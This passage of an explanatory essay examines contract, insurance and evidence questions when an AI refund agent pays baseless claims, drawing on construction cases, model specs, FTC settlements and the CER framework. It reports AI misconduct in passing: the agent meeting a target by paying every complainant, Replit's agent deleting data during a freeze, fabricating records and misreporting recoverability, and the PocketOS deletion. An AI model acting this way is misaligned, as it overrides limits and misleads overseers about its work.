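The Supreme Court held that the government, by prescribing the sewer's design, had impliedly warranted that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract required Spearin to examine the site, check the plans and take responsibility for the work until completion, but these duties did not shift the risk to him. Justice Brandeis wrote that checking the plans did not mean judging "their adequacy to accomplish the purpose in view". Spearin recovered the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him, plus $60,000 in lost profit. According to ASCE's *A new twist* (2021), virtually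 every state has since produced at least one case endorsing the rule.

Brandeis also noted that Spearin might have borne the risk of inadequate sewers if the contract had not specified how to relocate one. By that reasoning, a customer that dictates an agent's method takes the risk that the method is bad, while one that asks only for a result leaves the risk with the vendor. The refund manager gave both kinds of instruction. The $200 limit is a design specification, and it caused no harm. "Reduce the number of open complaints" is a performance specification, and the agent met it, so the retailer needs the vendor's promise in the sales contract to show that the retailer was entitled to more.

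### The wind farm foundations

A contractor may follow a prescribed design but fail to achieve a result it also promised. The leading English case on this problem is the UK Supreme Court's *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables* (2017), about two offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth.

In 2006, the energy company E.ON hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations. Gidwani's *Design obligations*, which gives the fullest account of the engineering, puts their number at 62. Each was a large pile with a sleeve over its top that connected it to the turbine tower. Grout filled the gap between sleeve and pile and transferred the load between them by friction.

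E.ON's technical requirements called for a design that followed J101, an international standard published by the Norwegian organization Det Norske Veritas. J101's formula for the strength of the grouted joint greatly overstated how much load the joint could carry, because the value given for one term, δ, was wrong by a factor of about ten. Gidwani attributes part of the problem to engineers carrying over knowledge from the much narrower piles used in oil and gas.

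MT Højgaard followed the standard, finished installing the foundations by February 2009, and obtained certification that they complied with J101. That September, Det Norske Veritas told the industry about the error. The sleeves could slip down the piles, and the foundations at the two wind farms had started to fail. The companies agreed to repair the foundations first and litigate over the €26.25 million cost afterward.

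The contract required works "fit for its purpose as determined in accordance with the Specification". The specification consisted of more than 300 pages of technical requirements, one sentence of which stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent but had broken a promise that the foundations would last. The Court of Appeal reversed that, calling the sentence "too slender a thread" to support such a promise, and awarded E.ON £10 for a separate breach that had caused no harm. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously for E.ON.

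Lord Neuberger, who wrote the judgment, found no conflict between following J101 and ensuring a 20-year life. The technical requirements set only minimum standards and made the contractor responsible for identifying where the design had to be more rigorous, so MT Højgaard could have complied with both by building something stronger. When a contractor agrees both to use a prescribed design and to meet stated criteria, courts in Britain and Canada generally hold it to the criteria, even if the customer chose or approved the design. It also did not matter that such an expensive promise was deep in a technical document, because its natural meaning was clear enough.

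Gidwani, whose firm represented MT Højgaard, doubts that in practice anyone would have let the contractor depart from J101. The contract ranked J101 first among the technical rules the design had to follow. In her view, the contractor had in effect guaranteed a standard that someone else wrote. Her objection has some force, because a bidder that pays to exceed a respected standard may lose the job to one that doesn't. But one of the two companies had to pay for a mistake in the formula that neither had made, and the contractor had signed a document that included a sentence about a 20-year lifetime.

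The judges also noticed that the sentence could promise either that the foundations would actually last 20 years or only that their design could be expected to give them that life. HFW's *A Supreme judgment that's fit for purpose* (2017) reports that the court adopted the narrower promise about design, but according to the court's own summary, it did not need to choose because the foundations failed on either reading. For an AI agent that issues refunds, the choice could decide whether the vendor is in breach. If the vendor promises correct refunds, one freak error is a breach, but if it promises a design that can be expected to produce correct refunds, an error is a breach only if it reveals a weakness in the design.

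Spearin won and MT Højgaard lost mainly because of what each had promised. Spearin had agreed to build the government's sewer, not to keep the site dry. Hill Dickinson's *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON* similarly notes that, under English contracts, the customer may bear the risk of an error in its specification if nobody has specified performance criteria.

### An agent with several authors

At least three parties shaped the refund agent's behavior: the model developer, the vendor and the retailer's manager. Spearin's rule covers the manager's instructions, but it gives the vendor little help because those instructions did not require the bad refunds.

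The developer's contribution is more like J101. Suppose the retailer had insisted on a particular model, and that model had a hidden tendency to give in to anyone who complained twice. If the vendor had promised only to connect the model to the retailer's complaint system, the retailer would probably bear the loss. If the vendor had promised that the finished system would resolve complaints, the vendor would be in MT Højgaard's position.

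Gidwani's objection is weaker here because the vendor, though it can't retrain the developer's model, can add a check that looks up the order before any refund goes out. This is like building a stronger foundation than the standard required, but it costs much less than doing that at sea.

### When a developer publishes how its model should behave

Model developers now publish long documents describing how they want their models to act. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, introduced a revision of the company's own document. Its five values are that models should be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest, help people decide for themselves and show care for those affected. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI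 sets the boundaries, businesses that build on its models direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

If OpenAI's model ran the refund agent, the retailer would want to rely on OpenAI's Model Spec. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, says the spec requires models to understand what people intend rather than just follow their instructions literally. An agent that closes complaints by paying everyone who complains seems to fail that standard.

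The retailer could argue that the document is an express warranty. Sellers can give one without meaning to, and the comments in the D.C. Code treat a seller's statements as part of the bargain unless there is good reason to think otherwise. OpenAI also called the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

But the argument would probably fail. A company can describe how it wants its product to behave without claiming that it already does, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has said its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision. The retailer's contract is also with the vendor, not with OpenAI. The vendor does have a contract with OpenAI, but even that license may disclaim warranties and exclude outside documents.

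The parties can avoid most of these problems by writing the document into their contract, as E.ON did with J101. But suppose the vendor promises that its agent "will operate in accordance with the OpenAI Model Spec". The vendor may mean only to follow a respected standard, but a court could find that it has also promised faithfulness to human intent. Like the 20-year sentence, that is a broad performance requirement inside a long technical document. The vendor would then owe the retailer an agent that follows the purpose behind its instructions, even though the developer has made no such promise to the vendor.

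A clause like that also needs a date. If a contract signed in September 2026 mentions only "the Model Spec", it could mean the version in force at signing or whichever version is current. The difference matters because the October revision changed some default behaviors and removed most of the detailed style guidance. Even with a date, the document may not settle a difficult dispute. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers that are already obvious for several reasons, so they do not teach a reader what to do in hard cases.

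### When the rules require a refusal

Microsoft's draft code for its own models creates the opposite problem. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft meant to guide model development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). In Anthropic's airline test, a model that obeyed this rule would probably have turned the customer away instead of upgrading the ticket in order to change it.

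Whether such a refusal is a breach depends on what else the vendor promised. Suppose the vendor promised that the agent would resolve 95% of complaints. Out of 1,000, the agent resolves 900, mishandles 40 and declines 60 because it could not finish them within the rules. The vendor is in breach if the promise covers all complaints, since the agent resolved 90% of them, but not if it covers only those the agent attempted, since it resolved 95.7% of those.

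Under the reasoning in the wind farm case, the vendor probably loses if the promise covers all complaints. The code limits what the agent may do, but the vendor could have met its target by passing the 60 cases to human staff. The vendor has a stronger argument if the retailer wrote the rule that blocked those cases. PBC Today's *On shaky ground* explains that Lord Neuberger allowed for contracts in which the promised result applies only to the parts of the design the customer did not prescribe.

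If the parties leave refusals out of the count, an agent that declined 800 of 1,000 complaints and resolved 195 of the other 200 would score 97.5% despite being almost useless. They could instead exclude only required refusals, up to a cap of perhaps 5% of complaints, and count all other refusals as failures.

Refusals can also leave the vendor uninsured. An exclusion like the one in the Cargill case could apply to refusals, as it could to the agent that answered nobody. If the policy instead covers an agent's failure to serve its purpose, the insurer can argue that the agent was supposed to refuse.

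### An order of precedence

Under the Uniform Commercial Code, as enacted in the D.C. Code's *Cumulation and conflict of warranties express or implied* (1963), courts read warranties as consistent where that is reasonable. Otherwise, the parties' intent determines which warranty prevails. To determine that intent, courts let exact or technical specifications displace general descriptions, and express warranties displace implied ones, except the implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. If a technical annex to the vendor's contract defined "resolved" as "ticket closed", that definition would probably displace the general words "resolves customer complaints". The retailer could still argue that the agent was unfit for its particular purpose, unless the vendor had disclaimed that warranty.

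A drafter who wants a more predictable result could rank the terms like this:

1. Prohibitions, meaning the law, fixed limits such as the $200 cap, and refusals that the developer's behavior document requires.
2. The purpose, in a sentence: "settle complaints on their merits and refund only customers who are owed money".
3. The customer's instructions and the technical annex, as means of achieving the purpose.
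4. The rest of the behavior document, in a dated version, and the vendor's sales material, as aids to interpretation only.

The contract needs a clause about risk as well as the ranking, because a court applies a ranking only if it sees a conflict, and the judges in the wind farm case saw none. The clause could provide that following an instruction excuses the vendor only if the instruction left no way to achieve the purpose. The vendor would then pay for the 3,000 refunds, since the agent could have investigated the complaints. If the manager had ordered the agent to pay every complaint under $200, the retailer would bear the loss.

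If prohibitions rank highest, the agent will sometimes knowingly do the wrong thing, and the customer with a valid $230 claim has to wait for a person. If the purpose ranks above the instructions, a manager can't be certain that the agent will follow an instruction as written, and the vendor will charge for taking on a risk that is hard to estimate. A retailer that does want to pay everyone who complains must then write that into the purpose, or the agent may treat the retailer's instructions as a mistake.

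Clearly promising a purpose may also leave the vendor without insurance coverage for breaking that promise, if its policy excludes breaches of express warranty as the Philadelphia form does. Before signing the sales contract, the vendor should ask its insurer to accept the wording of the promise in an endorsement, a written amendment to the policy.

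## Collect the evidence of what was intended

Ranking contract terms is useful only if somebody can prove what those terms said when the agent acted. In the refund case, the retailer, the vendor and the model developer each hold part of that proof, and routine deletion may destroy some of it within weeks. On the first day, an adjuster should therefore ask all three to preserve their logs, even though the logs are among the last things to read.

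### A working order

The table lists the contract first because its wording determines whose intention counts, and therefore which other documents matter. Next come the documents the companies wrote, then the records of what happened. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before any customer writes to it. An execution trace is a record, in order, of an agent's inputs, tool calls and actions.

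| Evidence | What it can prove | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and schedules | What the vendor promised and whose intention counts | Vendor and retailer | A schedule may refer to a document that has changed since signing |
| Technical documentation | The agent's functions and known limits | Vendor and developer | It may describe another version, or never explain when a refund is due |
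| Sales material | What the vendor told the retailer the agent was for | Vendor, and the retailer if it kept copies | Demonstrations may use easy complaints |
| System prompt and permissions | What people told the agent to do and what it was able to do | Retailer and vendor | Permission to pay $200 doesn't prove that anyone wanted the payment |
| Test results before release | What the vendor knew about the agent's performance | Vendor and developer | The test complaints may not resemble the retailer's |
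| Change records | Which model, prompt and settings were running on a given day | Vendor and developer | The vendor's records may omit a change the developer made |
| Execution traces | What the agent read and did, in order | Usually the vendor | They show what the agent did, not what it was for |
| Conduct before the dispute | How people understood the agent before they had a claim to protect | Everyone involved | Silence may only mean that nobody was looking |

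When the evidence conflicts, the signed contract usually outweighs the rest. The vendor's statements to the retailer before signing come next, along with the way both companies used the agent before the loss. Documents that only one company saw count for less, and explanations written after the loss count least. This order changes if an insurance policy makes one company's own intention decisive. Even then, one document may not be enough, as the insurers found with the circular in the Wild Rider case and the letter in the soy flour case.

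A buyer can improve its evidence before it signs. Loeb & Loeb's *Key Takeaways from AI Implementation Dispute Resolution Roundtable at Loeb's AI Summit* (2026) advises companies to demand demonstrations that use their real business processes, check the outputs against their own data, and confirm that the exact version they would buy has worked at comparable companies. The law firm also recommends running the old and new systems in parallel on the same work before launch. If the retailer's staff and the agent had both handled the same month of complaints, the staff's decisions would show what the retailer meant by "resolve". But such a trial could weaken the retailer's implied warranties.

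Investigators need the exact words of a prompt, because a summary can hide what somebody asked for. A manager's report could describe both "reduce the number of open complaints" and "resolve complaints fairly and quickly" as "handle the backlog". Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a federal case in New York in which government staff fed grant descriptions to an AI tool and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The government later blamed errors in the tool's output, and the court rejected that defense. The case concerned constitutional law, but the prompt would be just as useful in a contract dispute.

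It is easy to read too much into conduct. Suppose the vendor sent the manager a report on Monday evening and the manager replied, "Great numbers." If the report listed 600 refunds, the reply suggests that the retailer was content to pay them, but if it listed only 600 closed complaints, the reply proves almost nothing about refunds.

### Private documents and late explanations

A company's private papers may be irrelevant to what its contract means. In *Xetech Solutions Ltd v Pulsar Capital Holdings Ltd* (2026), a dispute over when a software developer had to hand over its code, the Abu Dhabi Global Market Court of First Instance applied English rules of contract interpretation. Under those rules, a court looks for the objective meaning of the words the parties chose. It can consider facts that both parties knew when they signed, but not their earlier negotiations. An internal vendor memo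 defining "resolved" as "closed" would therefore not help the vendor if the retailer never saw it.

The same memo could be central to the vendor's dispute with its insurer. If an exclusion refers to the purpose "intended by the named insured", the insurer has to prove what purpose the vendor privately had in mind. Private papers also matter when the question is what somebody knew or expected.

Explanations given after a loss are weak evidence because by then everyone knows which answer would benefit them financially. *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, decided in Delaware in March 2026, shows how a record made at the time can defeat them. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026) explains that Krafton, which had bought the company Unknown Worlds, tried to avoid a $250 million earnout, an extra payment that depends on how the acquired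 business performs. Krafton's chief executive had asked ChatGPT for help with the plan. Krafton later gave several reasons for firing the subsidiary's key executives, but the court treated the chat as evidence that the stated cause was a pretext, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026).

The Krafton case was about a person's motives, not a chatbot's performance, but managers often use AI to draft an agent's instructions. If the refund manager had told a chatbot, "I don't mind overpaying if the backlog disappears," that sentence would be better evidence of what the manager intended than anything the manager said after the $300,000 was lost.

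An agent's own explanation deserves even more caution. When somebody asks an agent why it did something, it generates a new answer, which may not match what caused the action. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent made by Replit deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies during a freeze on changes. The agent also generated about 4,000 fake user records. It wrongly claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion, so anyone who believed it would have overstated the loss.

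The PocketOS agent's written confession is unreliable in a different way. An adjuster who relied on it would record a plain breach of instructions, but the wording of the rule the agent quoted did not clearly cover the deletion.

### Performance claims that regulators checked

American regulators have compared several AI companies' claims with the evidence behind them. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as more than 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) reports that the underlying model correctly classified only about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. The model had been trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, according to Truth in Advertising, which quotes the complaint. Workado had not built the model and had never tested whether the detector was as accurate on the marketing and other everyday text its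 users typically submitted.

The commission alleged that the detector could not reach 98% "for its intended purpose". It seems to have inferred that purpose from what customers used the tool for rather than from what the model's makers trained it to do. A retailer could make the same argument against a vendor whose agent had passed tests only on simple complaints.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The 53% in the Federal Trade Commission's notice is the result for AI-generated text, so it doesn't show how often the tool mistook human writing for AI. A useless detector that labeled every text as AI-written would score 100% on that test. Even so, 53% is far below what the advertisement would lead a buyer to expect. The commission's final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about effectiveness when it makes the claim, and to keep that evidence.

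DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer" and, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles With DoNotPay as Part of AI Enforcement Operation* (2024), promised that it would produce "perfectly valid legal documents". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had neither tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its quality. The final order, which the commission approved in January 2025, requires the company to pay $193,000 and to have sufficient evidence before claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer.

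Texas's 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes hospital records, is less conclusive. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which are the same number. The state's attorney general called the figures "likely inaccurate", but Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reports. Reports of the settlement give no alternative figure from the state. Pieces paid no penalty, but for up to five years it must disclose how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises. It must also tell customers what its products are intended for and what their limits are, according to The HIPAA Journal.

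Pieces's method shows why such definitions matter. The company selected summaries at random, a second AI flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. The physician would never see an error that the second AI missed, so the reported rate could be too low. Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. Even if a perfect reviewer found no errors, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, which was enough for such a sample but too many for physicians to read them all.

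These settlements enforce consumer law and are not rulings on any contract. The burden of proof also differs, because the commission can object that a company had no evidence for its claim, while a retailer suing a vendor normally has to prove that the agent fell short. A vendor's failure to test its agent would support the retailer's case but would not prove that any refund was wrong. There is also no settled standard for how much testing is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects regulators to want information about both the testing and the training of a model.

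### Court rulings from 2026

The closest contract ruling is the New York Supreme Court's *Amenity Analytics, Inc. v Magnifi, LLC* (2026). Amenity sued for unpaid license fees, and its customer Magnifi replied that the software was "completely nonfunctional for the purpose it was intended". The decision does not call the software AI, but PyCon Israel's *Meet Our Gold Sponsors* says Amenity's products use machine learning to analyze text.

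Amenity asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial. The judge refused because the parties had not yet exchanged evidence and Amenity might hold facts Magnifi needed. His examples were messages about whether the software worked, communications with other customers about how it functioned, and updates made in response to complaints. He also objected that Amenity's witnesses relied on business records without identifying them. He did not decide what the software was for or whether it worked, so the case is mainly useful for showing what evidence to request. In the refund case, the retailer should ask whether the vendor's other customers had also seen refunds rise.

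In *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak ("Itzik") On, et al* (2026), a fraud case in the Delaware Court of Chancery, testimony contradicted a company's claim about its AI. An investor had lent $250,000 to Movado, which was developing a physiotherapy app. In its investor presentation, Movado claimed that the app was "visually monitoring the user", but one of the founders admitted under questioning that no working product existed and called part of the technology a "vision". The founders argued that the presentation contained forward-looking statements. The judge pointed out that it used the present tense and included no caveat, and ruled for the investor on fraud.

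The refund vendor's "resolves customer complaints" is in the present tense too, so the vendor could hardly call it a plan. But the retailer doesn't have to prove fraud to enforce a contractual promise, and the vendor has a working product. A larger contract dispute may test such promises more directly. In April, Ferrarin (2026) reported in *Health System Says AI Co. Botched $32M Software Project* on a Catholic health system's so far unproven complaint that a technology company had failed to bring the health system's data together on one platform.

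### The CER framework

In June 2026, Leung and colleagues published CER, a method for judging whether an organization could turn an AI loss into an insurance claim. An assessor considers one kind of loss in one use of AI and scores each of three parts from 0 to 3: control boundary, evidence reconstruction and insurance response.

| Score | Control boundary: could the system cross its limits? | Evidence: can an outsider reconstruct what happened? | Insurance: does the loss fit the cover? |
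|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limits, even if a prompt states them | No usable reconstruction | No clear cover, or an exclusion applies |
| 1 | Some controls exist, but they are incomplete or easy to bypass | Logs are incomplete or have no link to the loss | An ordinary policy might respond |
| 2 | Working, monitored controls are part of the process | The organization keeps records and matches them across its main systems | AI cover exists, with narrow triggers or low limits |
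| 3 | Continuous monitoring detects bypasses and declining performance | The records can support a claim or an audit | The cover explicitly addresses this kind of AI loss |

The assessor scores the control boundary against misuse by an authorized person, misbehavior by the model, and manipulation from outside, and uses the lowest relevant score. A written prohibition alone scores 0. The system must be unable to take the forbidden action, for instance because it needs approval from a separate account.

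Records meet the highest standard of evidence only if an independent reviewer can use them to determine, without relying on the policyholder's memory, what state the system was in, what inputs and context shaped its behavior, which controls and permissions applied, what the system did, and how that caused the loss.

For insurance, the assessor checks the trigger, the type of loss, the exclusions and the required proof, and uses the weakest of these as the score. The framework then classifies the risk using the separate scores for control, evidence and insurance, without averaging them. If each score is at least 2, the risk is "transfer-aligned", meaning it has probably moved to an insurer, subject to the policy's wording and limits. If the control score is 0, the risk is "unbounded", whatever the other scores. If there is some control but the evidence score is 0 or 1, the loss is "unreconstructable".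 If there is some control and the evidence score is higher, but there is no cover, the loss is "excluded or unavailable".

Leung and colleagues score three incidents from public accounts, and none qualifies as transfer-aligned:

- **PocketOS** scores 0 for control, because no technical limit stopped the deletion, 2 for evidence and 1 for insurance. The paper treats the backups as lost, but Railway's recovery of the data probably wouldn't change the control score.
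- **Replit** gets the same scores, because its agent could reach live data during the freeze.
- **Air Canada's chatbot** scores 1 on all three. A correct fare policy existed, but nothing tied the chatbot's answers to it. The customer had kept the chatbot's answer, while the published decision shows no airline records of the prompt, model or sources. He recovered 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

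The refund agent would score 0 for control even if the payment software blocked every refund above $200, because the baseless refunds that caused the loss were below that limit. The score would be a useful warning to an insurer deciding whether to sell cover.

It is much less useful for deciding a claim. A policy that covers an agent's failure to serve its purpose does not require technical controls unless its wording says so. Leung and colleagues accept that insurers often cover careless people without such controls, but argue that agents differ because they act fast, may have broad access and lack an employee's personal accountability. Those are good reasons for an insurer to add a condition to the policy or charge more for it, but they don't justify reading in a condition that the policy doesn't contain.

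The framework also defines a system's permitted state as what the organization "intended and technically enabled". The retailer enabled the 3,000 refunds but did not intend them. CER can show that difference, but someone must still prove the intended purpose from the contract and other evidence. CER's designers have not tested it on a large set of claims or measured whether different assessors give the same scores. They warn that businesses may keep only favorable records once insurers start using the scores.

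### Running the agent again

An investigator can test the agent by giving it the same complaints again, but should repeat each one many times and report how often the agent pays. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the result may differ from one run to the next. If the agent pays a particular baseless complaint 70% of the time, a single rerun has a 30% chance of making it look careful.

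The model may also have changed since the loss. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping an "immutable run record", which nobody can alter afterward. The record covers the model's provider and version, the settings and safety filters, the prompt and other context, and the agent's tool calls, outputs and actions. They think there is normally no need to preserve the model itself as well. If the companies dispute how the model behaved, the developer may need to keep the old version or give investigators controlled access to it.

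Such access could determine who pays. Suppose the agent had handled complaints sensibly for two months, and the bad refunds began the day after the developer updated its model. If the old version rejects the baseless complaints in repeated trials and the new one grants refunds for them, the update probably caused the loss. If both versions grant the refunds, the manager's instruction is a more likely cause. The retailer can't run this comparison alone, so its contract with the vendor, and the vendor's contract with the developer, should require the suppliers to disclose version changes, keep logs and produce them after an incident.

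Missing logs hurt whoever has the burden of proof, and sometimes the company that should have had them. Sookman (2024) notes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that Air Canada, which lost the case, gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. But courts don't automatically assume that missing records were damaging. In the Movado case, the founders had deleted email accounts and described their phones as lost or broken, yet the judge postponed deciding whether to make that assumption because it was unclear how much the missing evidence had hurt the investor. Delaware courts generally make it only if the records were destroyed recklessly or intentionally, so a vendor whose logs expired on an ordinary 30-day schedule might face no penalty.

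Complaint logs contain customers' personal data, so keeping everything forever isn't a good idea. Leung and colleagues suggest keeping only what the five questions require, for as long as somebody could bring a claim, and replacing names with codes.

### The minimum records for the refund claim

An adjuster could probably settle the refund claim with these records:

1. The sales contract, the vendor's license from the developer, and the relevant insurance policies.
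2. The sales pages, emails and demonstrations that the retailer saw before signing.
3. The manager's instruction, the vendor's system prompt and the payment permissions, with the date of every edit.
4. The vendor's tests before release and any trial the retailer ran.
5. The model version in use each day, starting a month before the loss.
6. The payment records for all 3,000 refunds, matched to complaints and orders.
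7. Execution traces for a random sample of 300 refunds.
8. The retailer's refund policy and a sample of refunds its staff approved before the agent arrived.
9. Reports and messages showing when anyone at the retailer or the vendor noticed the refunds.

With the sample, the adjuster doesn't have to investigate every complaint. If the retailer owed nothing on any of the 300, the adjuster can be 95% confident that it owed money on fewer than about 1% of all the refunds. At an average of $100 each, at most about $3,000 of the $300,000 is in doubt. The staff's earlier refunds would show how often the retailer refunded baseless complaints as goodwill, which could reduce the claim by much more than that.

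The list does not include a copy of the model because the payment records already prove what the agent paid. The companies would need the model only if they disagreed about whether an update or the manager's instruction was to blame.

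## Measure whether readers agree on what the wording requires

Even with complete records of what the refund agent did, two adjusters could disagree about whether it had "resolved" the complaints. The vendor and the retailer can find out how likely that is before they sign by giving several people the wording and some sample complaints, asking each person whether the agent kept the promise, and counting how often the answers match.

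*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two sources of disagreement: ambiguous words, which have several distinct meanings, and vague words, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Resolved" is both, because it can mean closed or correctly settled, and readers who choose "correctly settled" may still disagree about how much the agent has to check before it pays. A definition can remove the ambiguity, but the vagueness appears only when people apply the word to particular complaints, so the test needs specific cases.

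### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two readers give the same answer. Suppose two adjusters separately review the same 200 refund claims. Each decides that the agent failed in 160 of them. They give the same answer on 170, so their raw agreement is 85%.

That figure flatters them, because two people who usually answer "failure" will often match by luck. If each adjuster had handed out the same number of failures at random, both would say "failure" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both would say "no failure" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would agree on 68% of claims without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

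κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For the two adjusters, κ = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, so they achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

The adjusters agreed on 145 failures and 25 successes, and they split on the other 30 claims. At least one adjuster thought the agent had done its job in 55 claims, but they agreed on only 25 of those. If the policy covers failures, whether the insurer pays the other 30 depends on which adjuster reviews the claim.

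Kappa can mislead too. If each adjuster finds 98 failures in 100 claims and they agree on 96 claims, kappa is slightly below zero, because chance alone would produce slightly more than 96% agreement. It is best to report both kappa and the percentage of agreement, and to test the wording on a reasonable mix of successes and failures. Researchers often call a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but that label is only a convention, and a contract with $300,000 at stake may need a higher kappa.

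### How people read insurance terms

People are bad at guessing how many others share their reading. For *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008), Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson recruited 120 people from a concession line in a park and gave each of them one insurance dispute. In half of the disputes, workers who tested sandblasters had inhaled contaminated sand and developed a lung disease, and coverage depended on whether "pollution" had caused it. In the rest, a ski lodge's dynamite had shaken a neighbor's house, and coverage depended on whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Courts had disagreed about both kinds of case.

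Each person answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide", and then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. Sixty-four judges at a conference did the same exercise and estimated how many other judges would agree with them.

| Readers and term | Said yes | Agreement the "yes" group expected | Said no | Agreement the "no" group expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | 45.0% | 60.5% | 41.7% | 63.4% |
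| Public, "earth movement" | 40.0% | 67.4% | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12.1% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 22.6% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.5% |

Members of the public split almost evenly, yet both sides thought they were in a comfortable majority. Two people chosen at random from those who read about pollution would have given the same answer less than 40% of the time. The judges agreed with each other more, but those in the minority did not know they were. The judges who thought pollution had caused the disease expected about 70% of their colleagues to agree, but only 12% did. Only four judges gave that answer, so the exact gap is unreliable, but the seven judges in the minority on earth movement made the same mistake.

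A judge who wrongly believes that nearly everyone reads a term the same way may rule that its meaning is plain. The judge then has no reason to consider evidence outside the contract or to interpret the term against the insurer that wrote it.

Sympathy for one side does not seem to explain the split. Half the people in the park read a version in which "yes" meant the insurer would pay, and half read one in which "yes" meant it would not. In the pollution dispute, 14 of 30 said yes in the first version and 13 of 30 in the second.

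Solan and colleagues recommend that courts treat disagreement among judges as evidence that a term is ambiguous. An Ohio court did so in 1934, but the Sixth Circuit later refused, reasoning that a court must apply plain language even if other courts have applied it differently. The Sixth Circuit has a point, since a few eccentric rulings could otherwise make any term ambiguous. But a judge's confidence is poor evidence of plain meaning when judges who disagree are equally confident.

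The original experiment covered only two terms and did not define either. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated it with 1,380 people recruited online and 25 terms from real consumer insurance, each with a definition or a list of what it included or excluded. In one dispute, a policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drove lake waves into the policyholder's house. On disputes like this one, people still overestimated agreement with their own reading by about 15 percentage points on average, despite the definitions and lists.

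The researchers also misjudged which cases were easy. They wrote some disputes in which they thought the policy obviously covered the loss, and 89% of readers agreed. But only 72% agreed in the disputes where the researchers thought it obviously didn't. If people who study legal language can misjudge cases they wrote themselves, a vendor's lawyer shouldn't assume that "resolves customer complaints" is clear enough just because it seems clear.

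Asking readers whether a term is ambiguous doesn't reliably show whether they agree on its meaning, because their answers depend on how the question is worded. "Ambiguous" can mean that one reader is unsure what a text means, or that readers would disagree about it, however sure each of them is. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about statutes for *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, a paper introduced in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010). The students' answers strongly followed their policy preferences when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous in their own view, but not when they were asked whether other readers would agree on its meaning.

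Their result favors asking about other readers, whereas the results from the park suggest that people answer that question badly. Both can be true, because thinking about other readers may stop people from favoring the outcome they want without making them better at guessing how many of them agree. A drafter can avoid the problem by asking each reader to decide actual cases and then counting the answers.

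### Language models as readers

Surveys take time and money, so some lawyers have wondered whether they could use a language model to find out how ordinary people use a word. Newsom (2024), a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, described trying this in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*. James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, and the parties disputed whether the work was "landscaping" under his liability policy. The court did not have to decide that question, because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did not build playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

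Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the hours he had spent on the word "landscaping". He found no workable rule in dictionaries. A definition that required natural features would leave out paths and lights, and one that required decoration would leave out regrading a yard to keep water away from the house. He and a clerk then asked ChatGPT, and got a definition that included paths and fences and an answer that installing the trampoline could count as landscaping. Google's Bard gave a less definite answer.

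Newsom proposed using language models' answers about what words mean alongside dictionaries, never as a substitute for judgment. His example of a bad result was ChatGPT's answer for "toboggan", which described a sled but left out the knitted cap that the word can also mean in the American South. He advised users to vary the question, try several models, and report every version of the question and every answer. One could also ask the same question many times and report how often the answer is yes.

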